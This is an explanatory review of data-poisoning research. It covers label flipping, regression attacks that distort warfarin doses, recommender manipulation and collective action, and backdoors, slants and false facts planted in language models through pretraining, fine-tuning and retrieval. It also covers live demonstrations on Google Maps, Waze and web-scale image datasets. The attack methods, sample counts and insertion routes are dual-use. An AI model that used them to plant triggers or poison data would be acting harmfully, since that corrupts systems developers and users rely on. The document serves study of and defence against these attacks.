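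An attacker who concentrates the false labels on one class needs far fewer of them. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5 percent of the training data, made the model classify 95.7 percent of trucks as cars. But trucks made up only about 3 percent of the data, or roughly 290 records, so the 48 false labels covered about a sixth of the trucks. Changing two or four times as many labels made no clear difference, which suggests fewer than 48 might have been enough.

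Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. If an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy can fall by at most that class's share of the test cases. Here that is about 3 points, which the paper treats as smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Still, if the clean model had recognised most trucks, accuracy should have fallen by most of those 3 points, and it didn't fall at all. Either chance gains on other classes offset the loss on trucks, or the clean model was already failing to recognise many of them.

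Price also added likes to copies of bot accounts to make them look more human, since most of the bots had liked very few tweets. Eight of the nine models showed no significant loss of accuracy. The ninth fell to an average of 79.5 percent accuracy over ten runs when the copies made up 3 percent of the data, but two further runs with different accounts gave 93 and 94 percent. Price infers that a few accounts have an unusually large influence, and speculates, without testing it, that poisoning fewer than a hundred well-chosen accounts could lower accuracy by as much as 50 percent.

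### False patients and wrong doses

When a model predicts a number, an attacker can choose how wrong each false answer in the training data is. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked four kinds of linear regression this way in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They took 1,400 records from each of three public data sets, on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, and tested poisoning rates from 4 to 20 percent.

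Jagielski and colleagues' strongest attack approximately solves the attacker's two-level problem. The program starts with a set of false records, adjusts them in whatever direction increases the model's error, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops rising. Earlier attacks, designed for classifiers, changed only a false record's features, not its label. Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the value to be predicted, which on the house prices made the error up to 6.83 times as large as the older method did. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. Since this measure squares each error, a typical prediction was about 12 times as far off.

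Poisoning did the most damage where the data fitted a straight line well. The loan data fitted one badly, and even the clean model's predictions for them were poor. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when genuine records lie close to a line, an attacker can place false ones further away from them, where they shift the fitted line more.

The full attack assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the model. A simpler attack uses only general statistics of the data and limited access to the model. On the house-price data, it took about a tenth of a second, while the full attack took over five minutes. It usually did less damage than the full attack, but it came close in two cases and once did 11 percent more, on the loan data. On the drug data, false records designed on a substitute data set did slightly more damage to the real model than records designed on the real training set.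 In one house-price test, they did less than half as much. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives some protection, but it is unreliable.

The model trained on the health data predicts each patient's weekly dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A third of the 1,400 records went into training, so at a poisoning rate of 20 percent the model trains on 467 real patients and roughly 117 invented ones. The table shows how far this poisoning moved the predicted doses for LASSO and ridge, two common kinds of regression that discourage large weights.

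| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's summary gives 93 percent as the average change for three quarters of patients, but it is the smallest change among them, so their average must be higher. At a poisoning rate of 8 percent, the dose still changed by 75 percent or more for half of the patients. A dose can't fall by more than 100 percent, so any larger change is an overdose, unless the model predicted a negative dose, which a linear model can do. A typical patient on 30 milligrams a week would get about 72 milligrams if the dose rose by 139 percent.

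*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) also studied warfarin dosing, but with only 2 percent false records. It counted how many patients still got an acceptable dose, which is closer to what a doctor would want to know than squared error. Even this smaller attack led to more unacceptable doses.

### Fake customers and fake visits

Many recommenders work from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the cells are empty because people rate only a few items. The program estimates the missing ratings and recommends the items with the highest estimates. In a shilling attack, someone adds rows for fake users.

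The attacker registers fake accounts and has each one rate a set of well-known items much as most people would, so that it looks similar to many real users. Each account then gives the target item the top rating. Suppose the program predicts Anna's opinion of a film by averaging the ratings of people with similar tastes. If five such people gave the film two stars, the prediction is two stars. If ten fake accounts that seem just as similar to Anna then give the film five stars, the prediction rises to four. On a site with 100,000 users, those ten accounts are 0.01 percent of the total, but they supply two thirds of the ratings used in Anna's prediction. The attack works best on items that few people have rated.

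Other recommenders ignore ratings and look at which items people visit together. These are the target of Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. On YouTube, for example, a person co-visits two videos by watching one after the other in the same browser session. The site counts these pairs and treats videos with many co-visits as related. Popular videos would naturally have more co-visits with everything, so the program corrects for this. The formula that YouTube had published was

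similarity = c / (a × b)

where c is the number of co-visits and a and b are the total visits to each item. Amazon's published method divides by the square root of a × b instead. In both cases, the site shows the items most similar to the one a person is viewing.

Suppose a video has 10,000 views, and the last video on its list of recommendations has 50,000 views and 500 co-visits with it. An attacker wants to replace that last video with one that has 1,000 views. A bot needs to watch the first video and the attacker's video together 11 times under YouTube's formula, which divides by popularity and so favors videos with few views. Under Amazon's formula, it needs to do so 74 times. YouTube limits this advantage by leaving out videos with very few views.

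Attackers can also use the same formulas to push an item down. When bots visit a rival's video on its own, they raise its view count without adding any co-visits, which lowers its calculated similarity to other videos. This can remove it from the recommendation lists where people would have found it.

An attacker can make only a limited number of fake visits and has to decide which videos to pair with the target. Yang and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and consider three levels of attacker knowledge. An insider might have the full table of co-visits. An outsider could see the recommendation lists and view counts on YouTube, but only the lists on eBay and Amazon.

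Yang and colleagues then tried the attack on live sites. Using one ordinary computer for three weeks, they promoted 20 videos on YouTube. On average, each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. That total indicates the possible audience but does not measure how many people saw or clicked on the promoted video. They report that eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn were vulnerable too.

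This was poisoning, because the recommender had learned its co-visit counts from its logs. It also showed that outsiders could get false records into a working system and that the system would use them, which most laboratory work leaves open. Recommenders have changed since 2017, though, and the numbers in the example depend on the old formulas.

### A tweet that changes a forecast

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use recent tweets and price data to predict whether a share will rise or fall. The attack did not change the models' training. Xie and colleagues took a real tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym, and added the result as a quote tweet, which repeats someone else's post. They chose the tweet and the word using the model's own calculations, so an attacker needs a copy of the model. The test data covered 88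 shares from 2014 to 2016.

The researchers attacked only correct predictions. The better of their two methods changed 16 to 20 percent of these, depending on the model, while replacing a word at random changed 5 to 12 percent. Share prices are so hard to predict that the best models are right only about 60 percent of the time. If an attacker changes a sixth of the correct predictions and leaves the wrong ones alone, accuracy falls to 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. Altering more words or tweets had little further effect.

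Xie and colleagues also simulated two years of trading on one model's predictions, starting with $10,000. The trader finished with about $4,300 with the attack and about $7,500 without it, so following the model lost money either way. The additional 32 percent loss they report is a share of the original $10,000.

This is input manipulation, not poisoning, because none of the models trained on the altered tweets. Xie and colleagues did not test what would happen if the owner of such a program later added the tweets to its training data.

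### When the users are real

A group of real people can also agree to change their own data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues formalised this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes it as coordinated behaviour by users to steer a model towards a shared goal. This tactic is part of a wider body of work on users' data as a bargaining tool, which includes "data strikes". Each account has a different person behind it, so this isn't a Sybil attack, and many people would consider some of the causes legitimate. But it is still data poisoning as defined here if participants alter records so that the model learns what they want.

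A small group can change a classifier's output if the feature it manipulates is rare. Suppose a music site has 100,000 songs and a model that learns to assign genres from titles and the artists' own tags. Two hundred folk musicians want more listeners, so each puts the same unusual symbol in one song's title and tags that song as pop. If 50 other songs happen to contain the symbol, all tagged as folk, then 200 of the 250 songs with the symbol are tagged as pop. A model that follows the majority will label any song with that symbol as pop, even though the group supplied only 0.2 percent of the site's songs. If the group had instead chosen the word "love", and 10,000 other titles contained it, none of them tagged as pop, those songs would have outnumbered the group's by fifty to one and the attack would have failed.

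Suppose the group supplies a share α of the records, all containing its mark, and a share ξ of everyone else's records contain the same mark by chance. The group has a majority among the marked records when α is greater than (1 − α)ξ. The size it needs therefore depends mainly on how rare the mark is, and a tiny group can win with a mark that nobody else uses. Fewer members are enough if some of the other marked records already have the answer the group wants. The model must also use the mark to make its predictions. Many training methods discount features that occur only a few times, and a small group would achieve nothing against those methods.

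The mark works as a trigger, so the group has planted a backdoor. As with the trucks and Anna's film, the poisoned records' share of all the data matters much less than their share of the few records that bear on the prediction.

Later work deals with less favourable conditions. *Crowding Out The Noise* studies differential privacy, a way of training that adds random noise to limit the influence of any single record. This should also make a small group's pattern harder to learn. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several groups acting at once and finds that the result depends on their sizes and how well their aims agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work. Free riders are also a long-standing problem. A musician who leaves the symbol out until the model has learned it benefits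 without taking part, and if too many people do that, the model never learns it.

### Getting the records in and keeping them there

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the false records into the training set themselves. For an outsider, adding such records ranges from easy to nearly impossible. Anyone can send an email or watch two videos in a row. But to poison the warfarin model at the highest rate, someone would have to add over a hundred invented patients, with genetic test results, to a medical data set. Price's attacker has to find out who is labelling the accounts and when, and then supply a good share of the labels, perhaps by signing up as a paid worker.

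Laboratory experiments also often give attackers knowledge that they would otherwise have to obtain. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, gave their attacker a copy of the training data and called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". The warfarin results suggest that substitute data can work well for an attacker, though the house-price results show that it sometimes doesn't.

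Poisoned records may be removed before training. Nelson and colleagues did not consider that a user might look through the mail and delete the attacker's messages. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he trained his filter by hand and thought he already screened messages much as the researchers proposed. He was one careful user, and an organisation that retrains automatically has nobody doing this. The same emails might do less harm to other filters, such as SpamAssassin, that use word scores as only one of several tests.

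Xie and colleagues expected their altered tweets to get past human readers and Twitter's moderators, but they didn't test this. Their example changes a tweet to say that a company's details are "expected to be exercised in" on Tuesday, instead of "expected to be filled in". A program may treat "exercised" as a near-synonym of "filled", but a person would probably stop and reread the sentence.

How long the errors would go unnoticed is also uncertain. An office that loses a third of its legitimate mail would soon look for the cause, and a clinic where half of the doses had more than doubled should do the same. Owners of large models may notice late. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* points out that unusual test errors can reveal reversed labels, but only after the owner has paid for the training. A check of overall accuracy could miss the truck errors, but checking each type of vehicle separately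 on the same test data would reveal them immediately.

Errors in a bot detector may be the hardest to notice. In work reported by the business school MIT Sloan, researchers found that on many collections of labelled Twitter accounts, a rule as simple as whether an account had ever liked a tweet did about as well as complex models. They concluded that even a complex model trained on such data may not identify bots accurately on Twitter itself. Price's data have the same peculiarity, since most accounts with fewer than four likes were bots. A detector trained on them may already make many mistakes on the live site, where nobody has a list of correct answers, so its owner could easily assume that errors caused by poisoning were ordinary ones.

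## Laboratory attacks on language models

Language models train on so much text that an attacker must write a great deal to poison even a tiny share of it. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 170,000 documents of 1,500 tokens each. In a 2024 study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be safer because their training sets are larger.

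Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for at least one kind of backdoor, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the training data grows.

### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier research had recommended for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to see whether more clean text would protect a model of the same size. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated each setup with three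 different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by giving the models 300 openings of ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what followed, which is how unpredictable the text is. At a perplexity of 50, the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

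With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though its poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower.

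Adding honest text to the training set may do little to weaken a backdoor, because the trigger doesn't occur in that text. The model learns what follows the trigger only from the poisoned documents, whether the training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. More honest text could still weaken the backdoor indirectly by changing the parameters it depends on. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues think this may offset the dilution.

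Their largest model is small by current commercial standards, and it's unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a much bigger one. The available evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining and usually turns a language model into an assistant. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Bowen and colleagues that a model with 72 billion parameters learned a hidden backdoor more easily than one with 1.5 billion, which doesn't support the idea that size protects a model.

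### What stays constant

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

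In one version of the test, the model took about 4,000 poisoned samples to learn the backdoor, rather than 250. These came in about four batches of 1,024, each made up entirely of poisoned samples. A batch is the group of samples that the training program processes before each adjustment of the parameters. Packing more poisoned samples into a batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor requires a certain number of separate adjustments as well as a certain amount of text.

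The fine-tuning tests gave similar results. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the whole data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Those examples were 5 to 9 percent of the smaller set and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the larger one. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger, and the amount of clean data again made little difference. According to the formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to these results, a data set 100 times as large would need only about three to five more poisoned examples.

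The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered much more. Lowering it to a sixteenth in GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. So the number needed stays nearly constant as honest data increase, but it depends on the planted behaviour and on training settings that an outsider probably doesn't know. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, presents the result as a finding about poisoning in general and doesn't mention this dependence.

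Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a model trained on another copy's output can pick up its traits, even from seemingly unrelated text. A second copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4 percent of the time.

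Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains this. If every list mentions Michael, the training data can't show whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. Ordinary lists for other users rule out the second possibility. The same thing happened when an image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch and a false label. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it separately could therefore find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data. But adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

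General damage to a model seems to depend on the poisoning rate, the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting a trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model, the same number of false documents would therefore do less of this damage in a larger training set.

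Halder and colleagues found values of the exponent a that weren't whole numbers, although a standard argument implies that a should be 2. In that argument, false data move the parameters a distance proportional to the poisoning rate ε, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance, so halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter. They think rare, extreme examples in the data may be responsible, because such examples make the loss less smooth than the argument assumes.

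### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, although at first the backdoor worked almost every time in all versions. In fine-tuning, backdoors planted at the start nearly disappeared after the model trained on enough clean examples.

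More targeted training worked faster. Developers usually train a language model not to give harmful answers, a step called alignment. Souly and colleagues simulated it by treating German as the bad behaviour and training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and in Pythia the same method reduced it almost to zero. The examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, though, and a developer who doesn't suspect that behaviour has no reason to train against it.

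Souly and colleagues say they don't show a complete attack, because they didn't put their poisoned models through realistic alignment. They describe earlier results as inconclusive. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

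### From a trigger to a slant

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the prompt contains a trigger. Someone who wants a chatbot to misrepresent a war or a medicine has to change its answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger. If the subject is well documented, the training set already contains plenty of accurate text about it, and the false documents have to compete with that text. The gibberish experiment involved no such competition, so we can infer little from its 250 documents about how many it would take to change a model's account of a well-known event.

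Backdoors and slants overlap, because a trigger can be a common word or phrase. Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, according to Souly and colleagues. Abbas and colleagues report that one of the phrases was "Joe Biden", which made the backdoor in effect a slant against him.

Abbas and colleagues used African American Vernacular English as the trigger. They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus some prompts in the dialect paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. In the smaller model, poisoning 1 percent of the examples, or about 40 of 4,000, markedly increased the toxicity of answers to prompts in the dialect. Answers to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. The attacker doesn't need to send the trigger, because people who write in the dialect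 supply it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested poisoning with slanted opinions and no trigger. They wrote short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed 40 of them, repeated many times, into ordinary web text. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on this text, then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

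The largest clean model favoured the chosen company 52.5 percent of the time, almost an even split. At a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, that share rose to 63.7 percent, and at 0.1 percent it rose to 71.5 percent.

Graf and colleagues report poisoning rates but not the number of poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so that number is roughly the poisoning rate times 40 times the model's parameter count.

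| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects even when the rates differed tenfold. The pattern held fairly well across the other model sizes. This suggests that the count may matter more than the rate for some slants, not only for rare triggers. However, honest text had left the models almost neutral between these companies, so the false passages had little existing preference to reverse.

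The slant also mostly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models as assistants on clean examples. In the largest model at the highest poisoning rate, the increase shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect. If larger models continued to retain less, commercial assistants would keep very little of the slant, but Graf and colleagues tested no models near that size and used only one fine-tuning recipe.

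Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the slanted claims, presumably because those claims read like ordinary opinions.

### False facts against true ones

Researchers often say a model "believes" a statement when it gives that statement a higher probability than the alternative, or answers questions as if the statement were true. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on conflicting passages about 52 established facts. Some passages gave the right answer, such as 79 for the atomic number of gold, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as 78.

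When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. (The paper's summary gives over 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent false, which doesn't match the result at 50.) Honest statements therefore protected the models quite well when they outnumbered false ones nine to one. Even with equal numbers, the models usually didn't give the planted answer, perhaps because they had learned the truth in their original training.

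Churina and colleagues kept the length of training the same, so raising the share of false passages also raised their number, and their results can't show which made the difference. In many cases, answers stayed stable for a long time and then switched quickly. Surprisingly, answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts because they think developers might one day make AI systems safer by controlling what the systems take to be true. In their main method, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat a false fact as true, and the target model trains on them. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents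 cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false fact also influenced its estimates of bakeries' maintenance budgets. In one test, the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Most of the false facts persisted in both tests. Giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference.

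The plausibility of a false fact strongly affected how firmly a model learned it, and the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted this fairly well. A model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Crediting the claims to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no measurable difference, so an attacker might gain little by impersonating a trusted source. Stating the false fact clearly and consistently helped more than making the documents realistic.

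Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, testing 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Fine-tuning typically began to implant false facts at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. That is several times the 420,000 tokens that planted the gibberish backdoor, even though the conditions made planting easier. Half of the fine-tuning documents were about a single false fact, no honest documents in the set contradicted it, and the model trained on them last. Planting the same fact during pretraining would probably take more documents.

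Unrelated text may also matter more here than for a backdoor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a similar method and found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text also affected how much the models' answers agreed with the false fact.

### Five documents for one question

An attacker who targets retrieval needs far fewer documents. PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents per target question, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*.

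Suppose an assistant searches a million documents and passes the five that best match a question to its language model. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question writes five pages that match the question more closely than any honest page does. Those pages make up only 0.0005 percent of the collection, but they are all the model reads before it answers. As with Anna's film recommendations, the attack depends on the attacker's share of the few records the system uses.

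During training, a document changes the model's parameters slightly, but later training on billions of other tokens may undo the change. The attacker therefore has to repeat the poisoned text enough for its effect to last until training ends. A retrieved document, by contrast, only has to affect the answer the model is writing at that moment.

| What the false data planted | Amount of false data | Share of the data | What weakened it |
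|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of pretraining tokens | Not tested |
| German after a trigger, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 9% of fine-tuning examples | 50 to 100 corrective examples |
| Preference for a company, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 520,000 tokens | 0.001% of pretraining tokens | Clean fine-tuning |
| A false fact, 70-billion-parameter model | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Half of the fine-tuning documents | Conflict with basic knowledge |
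| One false answer, through retrieval | 5 documents | None of the training data | Removing the documents |

The low number for retrieval applies to a single question. At five documents each, slanting the answers to a thousand unrelated questions would take 5,000 documents, about as many as Slocum and colleagues needed to plant one fact. The planted pages must also rank above the genuine ones, which should be easiest in a data void, a topic with little reliable material, and much harder on a subject that thousands of good pages already cover. These experiments don't show whether outsiders can get their documents into the collection at all, for retrieval or for training.

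A model also seems to give up a false statement more easily if it has only read the statement than if it was trained on it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting false facts into the instructions a model receives before a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions of each fact. The model applied the facts in its work much as the trained models did, but it often gave them up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the facts when someone argued with it over several turns. So a user who challenges a chatbot's false answer is more likely to get the truth if the falsehood came from a retrieved page than if the model learned it in training.

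## Public demonstrations on live maps, datasets and search engines

Yang and colleagues got false records into a live service when they promoted videos on YouTube. Others have published accounts of similar attempts on maps, datasets and search engines.

### A handcart of phones

In early 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a small red cart of 99 smartphones through the city while the streets around him turned from green to red on Google Maps. According to Android Authority, each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) describes the phones as second-hand, whereas Digital Trends reports that he borrowed and rented them, so the cost of the stunt is unclear.

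Google Maps estimates traffic from the number and speed of the phones on a street, so the 99 phones in Weckert's cart, moving at walking pace, looked like a jam. According to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*, the jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an empty street, and it vanished when another vehicle using Maps drove past. If so, one passing vehicle outweighed 99 slow phones. That would make sense, because nobody can drive at normal speed through a real jam, while slow phones may belong to pedestrians. Weckert got the idea when Maps mistook a May Day crowd for traffic.

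NDTV cautioned at the time that he had shared few details and could have faked the video. Google's reply welcomed creative uses of its maps and didn't dispute his account. Android Authority reports that the company never contacted him directly. The jury text for the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* says the work sent cars down other routes. That is plausible, but any such drivers must have turned off before reaching the cart, and nobody seems to have counted them.

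This was input manipulation, unless Google later trained on the logged readings, which an outsider can't tell.

### A thousand cars on one server

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, had already shown that an attacker doesn't need phones. They tested Waze, Google's navigation app, on empty rural roads, mostly in the small hours. They scanned constantly for real users and stopped two tests when somebody came near.

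The researchers started with emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer and accept any position the operator gives them. On an empty road, one slow virtual car was enough to create a jam on the map. This worked in Texas and on 18 roads elsewhere in the United States and Canada. The fake jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. A fake accident report lasted about 30 minutes, unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". Fake accidents also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but fake jams didn't.

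On a road with other drivers, the false cars have to outvote them. Wang and colleagues worked out the voting rule by driving groups of virtual cars past the same point at different speeds. Waze's displayed speed fitted the formula

speed = (M × m + A × n) / (m + n)

where m is the number of cars in the larger group, M is that group's speed, n is the number in the smaller group, and A is the average speed of all the cars. Three cars at 10 mph and two at 30 average 18 mph, but the formula gives 13.2, because the majority counts for more.

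Suppose honest drivers on a highway are going 65 mph and the false cars are going 10. Waze showed a highway as congested below 40 mph. If just under half of the cars are false, the formula gives a displayed speed of about 51 mph, so no jam appears. If just over half are false, the displayed speed drops to about 24 mph. The false jam appears once the attacker has a majority, much as the median crossing time on the bridge jumped from 4 minutes to 15.

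Creating enough fake cars to outnumber real ones took little effort. One script registered 1,000 accounts in a day. Emulators need a lot of memory (a laptop could run only ten), so Wang and colleagues wrote a small program that sends Waze's server the same messages as the app. A single server then ran 1,000 virtual cars, using 2 percent of its processor. When virtual cars drove at 15 mph along an empty Texas highway, Waze showed a traffic jam within five minutes and kept showing it for the whole hour of the test.

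In another test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast virtual cars drove through every ten minutes. Because all the cars were virtual, neither test shows what would happen on a busy road.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Google, and an update in April 2016 made the app send positions only while the user was driving and hide the start and end of each trip. These changes addressed a different problem they had found, that virtual cars could follow real users without being near them, but did nothing to stop false jams.

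### Devices that have met

Wang and colleagues proposed limiting the number of virtual cars by having Waze check which devices have been physically close to each other. The server instructs one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi name, and a second phone confirms that it is nearby by reporting the name back. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98 percent of the time when the cars were within 80 metres of each other, and less than 10 percent of the time when they were more than 140 metres apart.

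Each successful check creates a link between two devices. A virtual car has no radio, so it can link only to the attacker's other devices. A program called SybilRank then calculates how likely a short random walk along the links, starting from a few trusted points such as the Wi-Fi in a café, is to reach each device. Few links lead from honest drivers to the virtual cars, so the walks rarely reach them and they receive low trust scores.

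Wang and colleagues tested the ranking only in a simulation, with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false devices. When the attacker connected all the false devices through one real phone, a false device ranked below an honest one in more than 98 percent of comparisons. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance, and someone would have to drive those phones around among other users.

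This makes each false identity harder to create, but one party can still pose as many, as Douceur showed. It also wouldn't stop someone with one real phone from creating a jam on an empty road. Weckert's cart would probably pass, because his phones were real and could have exchanged Wi-Fi names with any car in the next lane.

### Sixty dollars of expired domains

A false image in a training set can affect every model trained on it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could insert such an image.

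Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the pictures. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million addresses, each with a caption. When a domain owner stops paying and the name expires, someone else can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads the pictures see different things.

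"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found that an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even COYO-700M had plenty on the day of its release, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses.

| Dataset | Images | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month | Exact image hashes |
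|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | At least 0.61% | At least 7 | Already had them, but most download tools ignored them |
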